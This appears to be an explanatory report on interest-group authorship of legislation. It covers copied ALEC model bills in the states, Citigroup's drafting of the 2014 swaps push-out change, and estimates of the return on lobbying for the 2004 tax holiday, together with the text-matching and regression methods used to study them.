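The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if the same words appear in the same proportions and 0 if the texts have no words in common. For example, "a dealer may sell a recalled car" and "a dealer may not sell a recalled car" both use "a" twice and share five other words, which appear once in each. Multiplying the two counts for each shared word and adding the results gives 4 + 5 = 9. Dividing that by √9 × √10, or about 9.49, gives a score of 0.949. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) reports almost the same score, 0.948, for Oklahoma's law on the justifiable use of force and the ALEC model behind it, and there whole passages match word for word. But a high score doesn't guarantee that two texts have the same effect, because adding one "not" can reverse a rule and barely change the score.

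Even a perfect match doesn't show who copied whom. Jansa and Garrett linked each state's law to the text it most resembled, for two policies: limits on insurance coverage of abortion, and "stand your ground" laws, which let people meet a threat with force instead of retreating. In both cases the central text was an interest group's model rather than another state's law. But ALEC had based its "stand your ground" model on a Florida statute, backed by the National Rifle Association, that passed a few months earlier. A state that copied ALEC was therefore copying much of Florida's law too. Bills can also share wording without copying an interest group. The National Press Foundation points out that most opioid bills contain the same standard definition of an opioid.

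All of these methods miss a bill that takes an idea and rewords it. They also miss model bills that nobody outside the group has seen, unless researchers compare the legislatures' bills with one another. The Center for Public Integrity made that comparison in a separate analysis and found tens of thousands of bills with phrases in common, but its reporters traced the wording to its source for only dozens. One would let used car dealers sell cars under recall as long as they disclosed the recall somewhere in the paperwork. The National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* describes how a reporter traced it to a trade group for car dealers' associations. By then, legislators had introduced versions in 11 states, and two states had adopted it.

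Text matching also misses an industry's influence when it stops a bill. The Repair Association, which represents people who repair and reuse technology, wrote model bills that would make manufacturers supply manuals and parts to customers and independent repair shops. Matching software would easily find these bills and detect the repairers' influence. But as of 2019, according to the Center for Public Integrity, opposition from manufacturers including Apple, General Motors and John Deere had killed every one.

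Newer tools may catch more of the rewording. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compares state agencies' AI guidance for schools. It looks for matching strings of five, eight and ten words and uses a language model to score whether two sentences have similar meanings. It traces passages in West Virginia's and Utah's guidance to a template from an outside group, TeachAI. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposes using AI agents to search a database of bills by meaning and then run the similarity tests. Nobody appears to have used either method to repeat the 2019 national count, and the Center for Public Integrity closed in 2025.

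### Which states passed ALEC's bills

Some legislatures pass more copied bills than others. Hertel-Fernandez expected legislators to rely on ALEC when they lacked the time and staff to write bills themselves, especially if they already sympathised with business. He tested this with a 1995 scorecard that ALEC had meant for internal use but that ended up in an archive of tobacco industry documents. It listed 231 ALEC-based laws, including 21 in Virginia. The median state had passed three.

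A group has a motive to exaggerate its success, although less so in a document for its own use. The scorecard also named the model bills, so Hertel-Fernandez could check it. In ten states, he matched nearly all of the listed models to actual legislation.

He combined the scorecard with a survey of state legislators from the same year and used a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts. The data covered 49 states, because Kentucky's legislature did not meet in 1995. One version of the model was

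ln(expected ALEC laws) = constant + 4.69*T* + 0.74*S* − 0.023*L* − 1.63*P*.

*T* is the time legislators said they spent on campaigning, constituents' problems and other non-policy work, divided by the time they spent on policy. *S* is the share of legislators who named business among their strongest supporters, minus the share who named unions. *L* measures how liberal the state government was. *P* is an index of legislative professionalism, meaning the pay, staff and session time a legislature gives its members.

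Because the left side of the equation is a logarithm, a change in any variable multiplies the expected number of laws. Other things being equal, a state government 10 points more liberal would pass about a fifth fewer ALEC bills. The model predicts 14 ALEC laws where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most, compared with eight in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. An increase of one standard deviation in professionalism is associated with nearly two fewer laws, a large difference given the median of three.

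In another version of the analysis, Hertel-Fernandez replaced the index with legislative spending per member, excluding salaries, and found that states that spent more passed fewer ALEC bills. He did not test session length separately. The results for professionalism, policy time and ideology held up when he controlled for the number of laws a state usually passed, its unemployment and budget, and public attitudes to big business, but the result for business support did not.

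He then compared 1,236 legislators in ten states with other members of the same legislature. ALEC models made up 15% of the average legislator's bills, but the median was 3%, so a minority relied on them heavily. After accounting for ideology and party, he predicted that ALEC models would make up 17% of the bills of a legislator with no committee leadership post and 7% of the bills of one with at least three. Committee leaders generally have more staff, but they also have more experience and standing with colleagues, so staff may not explain the whole difference.

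Hertel-Fernandez also concluded that scarce resources matter more for conservatives. The gap in ALEC laws between the most and least professional legislatures was 11 in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a multiplicative model produces such a pattern even if scarce resources have the same proportional effect everywhere. If a lack of staff tripled the number of ALEC laws in every state, a conservative state might go from four to 12 and a liberal one from one to three, leaving gaps of eight and two. The regression term that tests for an additional effect was 0.008, with a standard error of 0.049, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The corresponding term for individual legislators was not statistically significant either.

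The larger worry is that the scorecard covers only one year. A state might have passed few ALEC bills in 1995 because it had passed many in 1994. The correlation between a state's 1995 total and its total on ALEC's public scorecard was 0.43 for 2009 but only 0.21 for 2008, so the ranking of states was only moderately stable. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Konstantin Kashin later matched nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals to state legislation over a much longer period, from 1995 to 2013.

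### Do legislatures with more staff copy less?

In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) studied the same question using nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. They first modelled whether a state adopted a policy and then, among states that did, how closely the law resembled the most similar earlier one. On a scale from 0 to 100, their model predicted a similarity score about 21 points lower in California, which has the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, which has the least. With a different index of professionalism, the difference was about 14 points.

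They also tested the parts of the index separately. More staff money, longer sessions and higher salaries each went with less copying. When they put all three in one model, only staff money was still linked to less copying, with a score 3.9 points lower for an extra $100,000 per legislator. That result was no longer statistically significant in a version of the model that relaxed an assumption the data had violated. Staff is the most plausible explanation, but they call their findings on this point inconclusive.

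This is indirect evidence about industry authorship, because Hansen and colleagues measured copying from other states' laws, not from interest groups' model bills. They also used ideology to predict whether a state adopted a policy, but not how much of the text it copied. Hansen and Jansa (2020) extended the work to 18 policies in *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures*. They found that legislatures with more resources rewrote more on average, but that those with fewer resources rewrote about as much on complex policies, perhaps because a complex bill has to be adapted before it will work in a new state.

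According to Jansa and Garrett, Kroeger, who also counted sponsored bills in California, found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC's models, which seems to contradict Hertel-Fernandez's result. The two findings may be compatible. A legislator with a large staff can introduce more bills of every kind, so the number of ALEC bills could rise while their share of the total falls. Introducing a bill is also much easier than passing it. In 1995 California legislators introduced 41 ALEC bills and New York legislators 37, among the highest totals in the country, but both states were among those that passed the fewest.

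Better-resourced legislatures probably pass fewer copied bills, even after accounting for ideology. The best evidence comes from Hertel-Fernandez, who controlled for ideology both among states and among members of the same legislature. But his study was not an experiment, and states that pay for a professional legislature may differ from the rest in ways he did not measure.

Outside groups may write just as many bills in states where fewer bills are copied. They still sponsor many in California, despite its professional legislature, and may write them specifically for that state. Having staff also doesn't guarantee original drafting. The director of Pennsylvania's nonpartisan drafting office told the Center for Public Integrity that the office frequently copies from model bills, and the Arizona House spent $10,000 to send six of its staff to ALEC's 2017 conference.

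### Would legislators have passed these laws anyway?

Most legislators whom reporters interviewed saw nothing wrong with copying. James Sanders, a Democratic state senator in New York, told the Center for Public Integrity that legislators should not spend all their time reinventing things. Others said that some laws, such as agreements that let doctors practise across state lines, work only if states pass matching versions.

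The efficiency argument is partly right. Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell studied laws against bullying and youth vaping and a model law on organ donation, and compared how much text each state had copied with how well its law worked. Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) reports that they found copying was associated with about 12% less success. Jansa still thought a copied law was better than none. He explained the shortfall by saying that negotiating a text brings out local problems and wins over the people who have to carry it out. Copying can also spread mistakes. Missouri's governor once vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error that Hansen and colleagues trace to an ALEC model.

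Efficiency is a poor defence for legislators who don't know what they are copying. Of more than 50 sponsors in the main report, 20 either did not know the source of their bill or claimed to have written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, was surprised to learn that he had signed on to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator. Pennsylvania legislators recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out both the bill's text and its author. Murt said he would never support limiting asbestos victims' ability to sue, but one of the 72 bills protected a company from asbestos claims.

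Left-leaning groups circulate model bills too, so the practice isn't exclusive to corporations. The State Innovation Exchange is a liberal counterpart to ALEC, and the American Heart Association has promoted taxes on sugary drinks. Few of the liberal copies became law, however, so these examples don't show that the two sides are evenly matched.

The hardest objection to answer is that sponsors choose texts they already agree with. *Text as Policy* (Linder et al., 2020) studied 500,000 state bills and found a lot of shared wording among bills whose sponsors had similar ideologies. Hertel-Fernandez found that ideology predicted the use of ALEC's model bills much better than party did. A conservative legislator who copies a tax cut from ALEC might have written one anyway. Dissent's *States For Sale*, a review of a book on corporate lobbying in the states, criticises treating every business-friendly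 bill as the work of lobbyists.

Still, a legislator can agree with a bill without having thought of it. Joe Haveman, a Michigan senator, sponsored a bill to shield the packaging company Crown Cork & Seal from asbestos claims that came from a merger in the 1960s. He worked on it with a lobbyist and thought it was fair, but he told reporters that it had nothing to do with any passion of his and that somebody had "targeted" him. He seems unlikely to have arrived at the subject alone. Model bills probably have the most effect on narrow questions like this one, where a legislator has general sympathies but no particular plan.

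The most troubling case in the investigation is another asbestos bill, ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act. It requires people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, to seek money from compensation trusts before they can sue a company, which can take months or even a year. Many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Their families can still sue, but for far less money. Legislators in at least 32 states introduced the bill, and 12 states made it law. Mark Behrens, a lawyer whose firm represents companies in complex litigation, testified for it or related ALEC models in at least 13 states. He also co-chaired the ALEC task force responsible for the model, and legislators in several states did not hear about that connection.

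By Carpenter and Moss's test, there is good evidence here of the industry's intent and of a shift in policy. The two sides disagree about whether the act serves the public interest. Behrens argues that it protects innocent companies from paying for harm they did not cause, while its opponents say that it uses up time dying patients don't have. Knowing how often companies actually paid for other companies' asbestos, and how many patients died waiting, would help a great deal in deciding whether those 12 laws were capture.

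## How did language drafted by Citigroup become federal banking law?

In December 2014 Congress narrowed a rule on banks' derivatives, using text that Citigroup had largely drafted three years earlier. Reporters obtained the bank's draft and related emails, whereas researchers usually have to infer who wrote a state bill from matching words. Citigroup later defended the change in writing.

### What section 716 asked of banks

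A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on the price of something else, such as a currency, a barrel of oil or a company's debt. An airline can use one to lock in its fuel price. *The Swaps Pushout Rule* (Crawford and Karpoff, 2015) gives the example of a credit default swap, which works much like insurance. A hedge fund pays a bank $125,000 a quarter for ten years, and the bank promises to cover the fund if a company defaults on $10 million of bonds. The $10 million is the swap's notional value, and no one pays this amount unless the company defaults.

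The insurer AIG sold credit default swaps on mortgage-backed bonds without setting aside money for losses, and in September 2008 it needed a massive federal bailout. Congress worried that a bank could suffer similar losses because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors, up to a limit, if their bank fails. Depositors therefore have little reason to ask what risks their bank is taking, and the bank can borrow from them cheaply. Banks pay fees into the insurance fund, but taxpayers might have to cover losses that exceeded it.

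Section 716 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled financial regulation after the crisis, was meant to keep some of the riskier swaps out of insured banks and became known as the "swaps push-out" rule. According to *Perspectives on the Swaps Push-Out Rule* (2017), a study by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, the rule denied federal assistance, including certain emergency loans, to any bank that dealt in the swaps it covered, rather than forbidding them outright. Because no large bank would give up that assistance, the rule was effectively a ban.

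The ban covered most swaps on shares and physical commodities. It also covered credit default swaps that did not go through a clearing house, which stands between the two parties and pays if one of them fails. Banks could keep interest rate and currency swaps, which made up the great majority of swaps, and could use any swap to hedge their own risks. They could also move the forbidden swaps to an affiliate without insured deposits. JPMorgan Chase, for instance, could have moved them from its bank to its securities firm. The section took effect in July 2013, but regulators gave the banks that needed it at least two more years to comply, and Congress changed the section before then.

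### From Citigroup's proposal to a spending law

Several large banks tried to get the rule repealed in 2011. When it became clear that repeal could not pass, Citigroup pitched an alternative, according to Mother Jones' *See How Citigroup Wrote a Bill So It Could Get a Bailout* (2013). It would let banks keep most kinds of swaps and require them to move out only those based on certain pools of assets, such as mortgages.

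The *Swaps Regulatory Improvement Act* (H.R. 992), which the U.S. House of Representatives passed two years later, makes the same distinction. It lets banks deal in any swap "other than a structured finance swap", which it defines as one "based on an asset-backed security". An asset-backed security pays out from a pool of loans or similar assets. Banks may keep these swaps if they use them for hedging or risk management, or if regulators approve the type of security.

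*Banks' Lobbyists Help in Drafting Financial Bills*, a New York Times investigation (Lipton and Protess, 2013), found that more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected Citigroup's recommendations. Citigroup had prepared two crucial paragraphs with other banks, and lawmakers copied them almost word for word, making two words plural. These paragraphs are better evidence than the line count, because much of the bill merely extends the section to US branches of foreign banks, largely by replacing "insured" with "covered", and a bank could write all of those lines without gaining much.

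Howard (2015), Citigroup's deputy general counsel, gave the history of the text in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Elijah Cummings:

| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | House Financial Services Committee approves H.R. 1838, an earlier bill with very similar language | Voice vote |
| March 2013 | House Agriculture Committee approves H.R. 992 | 31–14 |
| May 2013 | House Financial Services Committee approves H.R. 992 | 53–6 |
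| October 2013 | House passes H.R. 992 | 292–122 |
| June 2014 | House Appropriations Committee adds the text to a spending bill, H.R. 5016 | Voice vote |
| July 2014 | House passes H.R. 5016 | 228–195 |
| December 2014 | President Obama signs the final spending law, with the text as section 630 | |

Howard offered this as proof of a lengthy, transparent and bipartisan process. He also treated the 2012 voice vote as unanimous, but a voice vote doesn't record how each member voted and shows only that nobody insisted on a count.

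The table does not include the Senate, whose version of the bill went to the Banking Committee in March 2013 and got no further, according to LegiScan's *US HB992* (2013). Treasury Secretary Jack Lew called the measure "disruptive and harmful", and Obama signalled that he opposed it too.

In December 2014 congressional leaders put the text into a $1.1 trillion bill needed to keep the government open. Mother Jones' *Citigroup Wrote the Wall Street Giveaway The House Just Approved* (2014) described the measure as all but dead until then, although the House had passed it again in July. Warren and a Republican senator, David Vitter, proposed an amendment to remove it. But the House would have had to approve the change, and its members had already left Washington, an analyst told American Banker. That same week the House voted 417–7 for a terrorism insurance bill with an unrelated derivatives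 provision, which removed requirements for companies such as utilities to post collateral on swaps they used for hedging.

### What members knew

Daniel Kildee, a Michigan Democrat, voted for H.R. 992 in the Financial Services Committee. He said in WAMC's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill* that nobody had told him Citigroup had drafted so much of it. He found out from the press and voted against the bill on the House floor. He thought other members might also have taken "a closer look" if they had known. The public usually sees a lobbyist's draft only if somebody leaks it.

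Committee members had some warning that the bill was contentious. *Swap push-out reform bill passes committee despite Waters opposition* reported that Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, unexpectedly withdrew her support at the meeting where the committee voted on it. Most of the Democrats on the committee voted for the bill anyway.

Publicity had a small effect. After the Times story, three Democrats who had supported the bill in committee opposed it on the floor, according to Mother Jones' *House Passes Bill Written by Citigroup Lobbyists* (2013). MapLight's *Democrats Voting for Derivatives Bill Receive More Money From Citigroup* (2013) counted 70 House Democrats for the bill and 119 against. If all 70 had switched, the bill would still have passed by 222 votes to 192. A House aide called it "a free vote", meaning that Democrats in difficult seats could support a bill that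 was going to pass anyway and collect industry money for their campaigns.

Lipton and Protess reported that the committee members who supported Wall Street's bills that May had received twice as much money from financial institutions as those who opposed them. Donors also give to people who already agree with them, so this does not show that the banks bought votes. Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat who co-sponsored H.R. 992, had received $66,450 from Citigroup in the previous election cycle, more than anyone else in the House. He had also worked at Goldman Sachs, and may have needed little persuading. Himes called the fund-raising that members have to do "appalling" and said it opened the possibility of corruption.

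Lee Drutman, who had worked on banking policy in Congress in 2009 and 2010, blamed a shortage of staff. He told WAMC that aides were stretched extremely thin, and that lobbyists offered to write the bill and talking points and to find co-sponsors. This help is the legislative subsidy that Hall and Deardorff described. Nick Allard, a longtime lobbyist, replied that it doesn't matter who wrote the words, because the member who proposes them has to defend them. That standard is reasonable, but a member who doesn't know that a bank wrote the text can hardly ask the right questions about it.

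### Citigroup's defence

Howard made three arguments for the change. Splitting a bank's swaps among several companies would make it harder to wind the bank down if it failed. Other parts of Dodd-Frank already reduced the risks of swaps, for example by sending standard ones through clearing houses. And the rule would raise costs for clients, who might take their business to foreign banks.

The argument about costs depends on netting, which lets two parties set their debts against each other. Suppose a food company is $8 million behind on its interest rate swaps with a bank but $6 million ahead on its wheat swaps. If the wheat swaps are with the same bank, the company owes a net $2 million and needs to provide collateral only for that amount. If they are with the bank's affiliate, the company may have to provide collateral for the full $8 million, even though its overall position is the same.

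Citigroup could cite critics of section 716 who had no obvious reason to favour the bank. Barney Frank, the Democrat whose name is on the Dodd-Frank Act, told the committee in 2012 that the section "added nothing in terms of protection". Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified that it was "not evident" why moving swaps to an affiliate would make the whole company safer. Howard also pointed out that section 716 had itself been added to Dodd-Frank at the last minute, with little debate. Frank said he had accepted it because the law needed 60 votes in the Senate.

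In a 2013 statement, Citigroup also argued that the rule would push swaps into "less regulated corners of the financial system". This is less convincing, at least for swaps that moved to an affiliate. Crawford and Karpoff compared how much capital a banking group would need if it held the swaps in the bank or in an affiliate. Capital is the difference between what a firm owns and what it owes, and it absorbs losses. Banks usually want less of it because borrowing can raise shareholders' returns.

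In their example, a bank that sells a hedge fund protection on $10 million of bonds needs capital of up to 15%, or $1.5 million. An affiliated securities firm would start from roughly the same amount under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission had proposed. If the company that issued the bonds gets into trouble, the price of the same protection might rise after a year from $125,000 to $175,000 a quarter, and the seller might then have to give the hedge fund about $1.44 million in collateral. A bank would not have to deduct this collateral from its capital, but the securities firm would, raising its total capital cost for the swap to $2.94 million.

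Crawford and Karpoff warn that other assumptions could reverse the result, but they conclude that the banks probably fought the rule mainly to avoid higher capital requirements. Citigroup may have had another reason, because credit rating agencies rated its securities firm below its bank, and it could have had to post more collateral on swaps at the lower-rated firm. Its four largest competitors had no such ratings gap.

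### How much risk returned to the banks?

Opponents of the change mostly argued that it exposed taxpayers to another bailout. House Agriculture Committee Democrats (2013) told colleagues that some of the derivatives affected had contributed to the 2008 crisis. Thomas Hoenig, the FDIC's vice chairman, said the original rule covered more than $14 trillion of derivatives, held mainly by three banks, and that this was "where the greatest risk lies". The FDIC later gave a figure of nearly $10 trillion. Warren (2015) contrasted that figure with the 2008 bank rescue, which had cost less than $1 trillion, in *Accountability for Large Financial Institutions*.

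That comparison is misleading because the $10 trillion is notional value, which is usually far more than anyone could lose, while the rescue money was real. A more serious problem with the bailout argument is that it may hardly matter which subsidiary has the swaps. Crawford and Karpoff point out that a banking group would almost certainly rescue its own securities firm, whose failure could ruin the group's reputation. If the whole group failed, regulators would probably use a Dodd-Frank procedure that puts the losses on the parent company's shareholders and long-term lenders and keeps its subsidiaries running. No large banking group had been through that procedure when they wrote, so this was a prediction.

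Warren and Cummings asked GAO to examine the change. GAO found that the amended rule had led four banks to push out about $265 billion of swaps, less than 1% of their derivatives by notional value. The original rule would have affected 11 banks and as much as $10.5 trillion of swaps, or about 6% of their derivatives.

GAO calculated that the $10.5 trillion is almost 40 times the $265 billion, but this exaggerates the difference. The $265 billion covers only new swaps between July 2015 and September 2016. The $10.5 trillion covers everything the 11 banks held at the end of that period, including older swaps and hedges that the original rule would have let them keep. Even so, Congress had clearly removed most of the rule.

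GAO also found that pushing out swaps raised costs and risks for banking groups and their clients, and that the original rule would probably have raised them more. Much of the evidence for this came from interviews with the banks and clients, who had an interest in the answer. GAO calculated that the 11 banks had enough financial resources in September 2016 to support the risks of their swaps, but this is only partly reassuring because markets were fairly calm at the time.

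### Was it capture?

Citigroup's intent and action are easy to establish under Carpenter and Moss's test. The bank wrote the proposal, lobbied for it and said publicly that it had taken "a lead role". Its text probably also affected the outcome. Full repeal did not have the votes, so the original rule might well have survived without a compromise that Democrats could support. Someone else might also have written a milder one.

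Policy clearly moved towards the industry, but it is harder to say whether it moved away from the public interest. It did if the original statute's purpose defines the public interest, because Congress had wanted these swaps out of insured banks. But Congress can change its mind, and Frank's view of section 716 suggests that some of the people who passed it never believed in it.

It might be fairer to define the public interest as banks being able to absorb their own losses on swaps, at a cost their clients can bear. By that standard, the most likely harm is that banks could again hold these swaps with less capital, a concern that was largely missing from the debate over bailouts. Crawford and Karpoff thought the push-out rule was an inefficient way to make banks hold more capital, and that legislators who wanted that should simply require it. The evidence for corrosive capture is therefore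 only weak. If this was capture, it was probably the weak kind, since Dodd-Frank's other rules on derivatives stayed in place and the public was still better off with them.

Citigroup's draft determined which swaps banks could keep. Attaching the provision to the spending bill as a rider did not make it more generous, because section 630 has the same wording as H.R. 992. The rider hardly mattered in the House, which had already passed H.R. 992 by a margin of 170 votes, but it was probably decisive in the Senate. Senators who opposed the change had to accept it or risk a government shutdown, and Obama faced the same choice when he considered a veto. We don't know whether the Senate would have passed H.R. 992 on its own, because senators never had to vote on it.

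The Systemic Risk Council, a group of former regulators and others led by a former FDIC chairman, objected to the procedure as well as the policy. It argued that changes to Dodd-Frank that could not pass "on their own merits" should not become riders. By then anyone following the debate knew who had drafted the provision. The disclosure had come in time for Kildee to change his vote, but the provision stayed in the bill that funded the government.

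### A bill that helped before it passed

Lipton and Protess documented a second case of industry drafting from the same period. A House bill would have required regulators to exempt many derivatives trades between affiliates of the same company. Michael Bopp, a lawyer for a coalition of non-financial companies that used derivatives to hedge, proposed wording for it. When a House aide sent him a possible compromise, he returned it with further changes. The committee put his suggestion almost word for word into a version that passed the House in 2012. Bopp said that congressional aides had asked him for the draft and that his wording was meant to limit the exemption.

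The bill had not become law by April 2013, when federal regulators issued their own rule on these trades. The rule was much less demanding than the industry had feared, and the industry partly credited pressure from Congress.

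## What do companies gain from tax provisions they help to write?

A few words of tax law can be worth billions of dollars to a handful of companies, while other taxpayers each bear too little of the cost to notice. Because the value of tax breaks is measured in dollars, researchers have used them to estimate the return on lobbying. The most quoted estimate, $220 for every dollar spent, is based on a tax holiday that Congress passed in 2004 and is probably far too high.

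### The 2004 tax holiday

At the time, the United States taxed its companies on profits earned anywhere in the world, but a company could usually postpone the tax on a foreign subsidiary's profits until it brought the money home. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 gave companies one year in which to deduct 85% of the foreign profits they brought home. They paid the usual 35% on only the remaining 15%, so the effective rate was

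0.15 × 35% = 5.25%.

The University of Kansas's *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009) reports that 843 companies brought home more than $312 billion at the 5.25% rate. If Congress had let them deduct 75% of that money instead of 85%, the rate would have been 8.75%, and they would have owed about $10.9 billion more, ignoring credits for foreign taxes. The size of that difference would have been hard to guess from the bill alone.

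Large companies can quickly work out how a tax proposal would affect them financially. An older article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation describes an Exxon lobbyist who phoned his office while a House committee was amending a tax bill. Within fifteen minutes, he knew what a windfall profits proposal would cost Exxon. The man sitting next to him thought big corporations often had more staff working on a single tax proposal than the Treasury did.

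The tax holiday grew out of a trade dispute, as Chen, Gunny and Ramanna explain in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (2014). The World Trade Organization had ruled that a US tax break for exporters was illegal, and in March 2004 the European Union began imposing tariffs that were to rise every month. Repealing the tax break would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and lobbyists competed to suggest uses for the money. More than fifty multinationals, including Apple, Eli Lilly and Intel, formed a coalition to ask for the holiday. Exporters with little money abroad wanted a tax break for domestic manufacturing instead, and Congress granted both. Chen and colleagues describe companies proposing and campaigning for the holiday, but not drafting it, so the evidence of industry authorship is weaker than in Citigroup's case.

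Congress wanted the money to create jobs. The Act encouraged companies to spend it on hiring and research, and barred them from spending it on executive pay or buying back their own shares. Companies could easily get around the ban. A company that had already set aside $100 million in American cash for research could pay for the research with foreign profits instead and use the American cash to buy back shares.

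Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes found in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say* that the tax holiday did not increase domestic investment, employment or research, even at companies that had lobbied for it. Each extra dollar companies brought home was associated with 60 to 92 cents more in payouts to shareholders. *Repatriating Offshore Funds*, a 2011 report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the 15 companies that brought home the most money then cut 20,931 American jobs. That number is weaker evidence because large companies cut jobs for many reasons.

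The tax holiday is a stronger case of capture under Carpenter and Moss's test than the swaps provision. Congress wrote a public purpose into the law, researchers found that the law had not achieved it, and the companies had campaigned openly for its passage. Many legislators seem to have sincerely expected new jobs, but the test concerns only the industry's intent.

### Where the $220 comes from

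Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, calculated the $220 return. The holiday suited their purpose because it lasted only one year and companies disclosed its effects in audited accounts. A summary of the study, quoted in the blog post *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009), gives the numbers:

| | Companies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
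| Reported using the holiday | 496 | |
| Disclosed enough to analyse | 476 | $298 billion brought home |
| Lobbied for the lower rate | 93 | $208 billion brought home |
| Lobbying spending of those 93 | | $282.7 million |
| Estimated tax savings of those 93 | | $62.5 billion |

The $62.5 billion in tax savings was about 221 times the $282.7 million spent on lobbying. Eli Lilly's return was higher. It spent $8.52 million on lobbying in 2003 and 2004 and saved more than $2 billion, or more than 234 times what it spent.

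The savings depend on what the companies would have done without the holiday. Taxing $208 billion at 5.25% instead of 35% saves $61.9 billion, which is close to the study's figure. The estimate therefore seems to assume that the companies would otherwise have brought all of this money home and paid the full rate, which they almost certainly would not have done. Companies that left old profits abroad eventually paid much less than 35%, because the 2017 tax law taxed those profits at 15.5% if held in cash and 8% if not.

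Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation made a very different estimate. It expected companies to bring home only about $100 billion without the holiday, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and put the cost to the government at $3.3 billion over ten years. The 93 companies brought home two-thirds of the $312 billion. If they also received two-thirds of the $3.3 billion, they gained about $8 for each dollar they spent on lobbying. This is probably too low, since even a company that would never have paid the full tax gained something from having the cash at home.

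Even if we could measure the savings perfectly, we would not know what lobbying achieved. The researchers did not identify the other 383 companies in the sample as having lobbied for the holiday, yet those companies brought home about $90 billion. Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million on lobbying, which only somewhat raised the chance that the holiday would pass. If it had stayed out of the campaign, the other 92 lobbying companies might well have won anyway, and Eli Lilly would have saved the same $2 billion.

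Looking only at a successful campaign also overstates the average return on lobbying. In 2011 companies campaigned for a second tax holiday, and the Center for Public Integrity (2011) reported that they had spent millions of dollars, employed dozens of lobbyists and signed up 73 members of Congress as co-sponsors. They gave up in March 2012. If a $1 million campaign wins $220 million one time in twenty, the average return is $11 per dollar, not $220.

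Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor (2009) that the estimate was, if anything, conservative, because it counted all the companies' spending on tax lobbying, not just their spending on this Act. Counting all of it does understate the return, but correcting for that alone would bring the figure from $8 back to $220 only if less than 4% of the companies' tax lobbying concerned the holiday. Mazza also said that nobody knew whether such a return was normal.

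### Attempts at a better estimate

Companies with the most money abroad had the most reason to lobby, so lobbying and tax savings would go together even if lobbying did nothing. Chen and colleagues tried to get around this with an instrumental variable, something that affects lobbying but should not otherwise affect the outcome. For each of 511 politically active companies with foreign operations, they used the ideology of the member of Congress to whom the company had given the most in 2001–02. They reasoned that a company with a conservative ally would need to spend less on lobbying for a tax cut, and that the ally's ideology would not otherwise affect how much money the company brought home.

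They also allowed for foreign taxes, which companies can credit against their US tax. The median company had already paid 25.59% abroad, so the holiday saved it 0.85 × (35% − 25.59%), or about 8 cents for each dollar it brought home, rather than nearly 30. Companies would have saved much more on money from tax havens.

In Chen and colleagues' main result, a $1 million increase in lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings for the median company. When they used a company's total lobbying instead of the increase, $1 million was associated with only $7.21 million in savings. The smaller estimate deserves more trust because an instrument is useful only if it predicts lobbying well. The F-statistic that measures this was 39.59 for total lobbying but 2.79 for the increase, far below the recommended minimum of 8.94.

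The regressions explain how much money each company brought home under a tax holiday that was open to all of them, so neither number quite measures the return on getting a law passed. An ally's ideology might also reflect a company's industry, and drug and technology companies had unusually large profits abroad.

*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) compares lobbying by all US companies with public financial statements in one year with their effective tax rates, the share of profit paid in tax, in the next. The paper reports that spending 1% more on lobbying appears to lower the rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points for the average company that lobbies.

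An effect that large is hard to believe. Doubling a lobbying budget takes about 70 increases of 1%. At half a point each, that would lower the tax rate by 35 points and wipe out the federal corporate tax of the time. The result might hold for very small changes, but it doesn't justify extrapolating to larger ones. Measuring taxes a year later makes it less likely that low taxes caused the lobbying, but a company planning a large investment could still have hired lobbyists to protect the deductions it expected.

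### If lobbying pays so well, why is there so little of it?

A company that could really turn $1 into $220 should keep spending until the opportunity ran out. In 1972, Tullock asked why campaign contributions were so small when the returns seemed so large. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) updated the question. In its most striking example, $192,000 in contributions saved a sugar subsidy in 1985 that was worth, on one estimate, more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 per dollar. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies did not have a political action committee, the kind of fund through which companies' managers give to candidates. Only 4% of these committees' contributions to congressional candidates came close to the legal limit.

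Ansolabehere and colleagues think contributions rarely buy votes, so the enormous returns attributed to them are mostly an illusion. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of voting in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. Legislators' party, personal beliefs and constituents mattered much more. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion that candidates and parties raised for the 2000 elections, in gifts averaging $115, so politicians did not depend on companies. Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most of these individuals give for the same sort of reasons that people give to charity.

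It is still unclear why companies give at all. They may give a little and get a little back, pay for access to busy legislators, or try to elect candidates who already agree with them. Executives may also enjoy meeting famous politicians.

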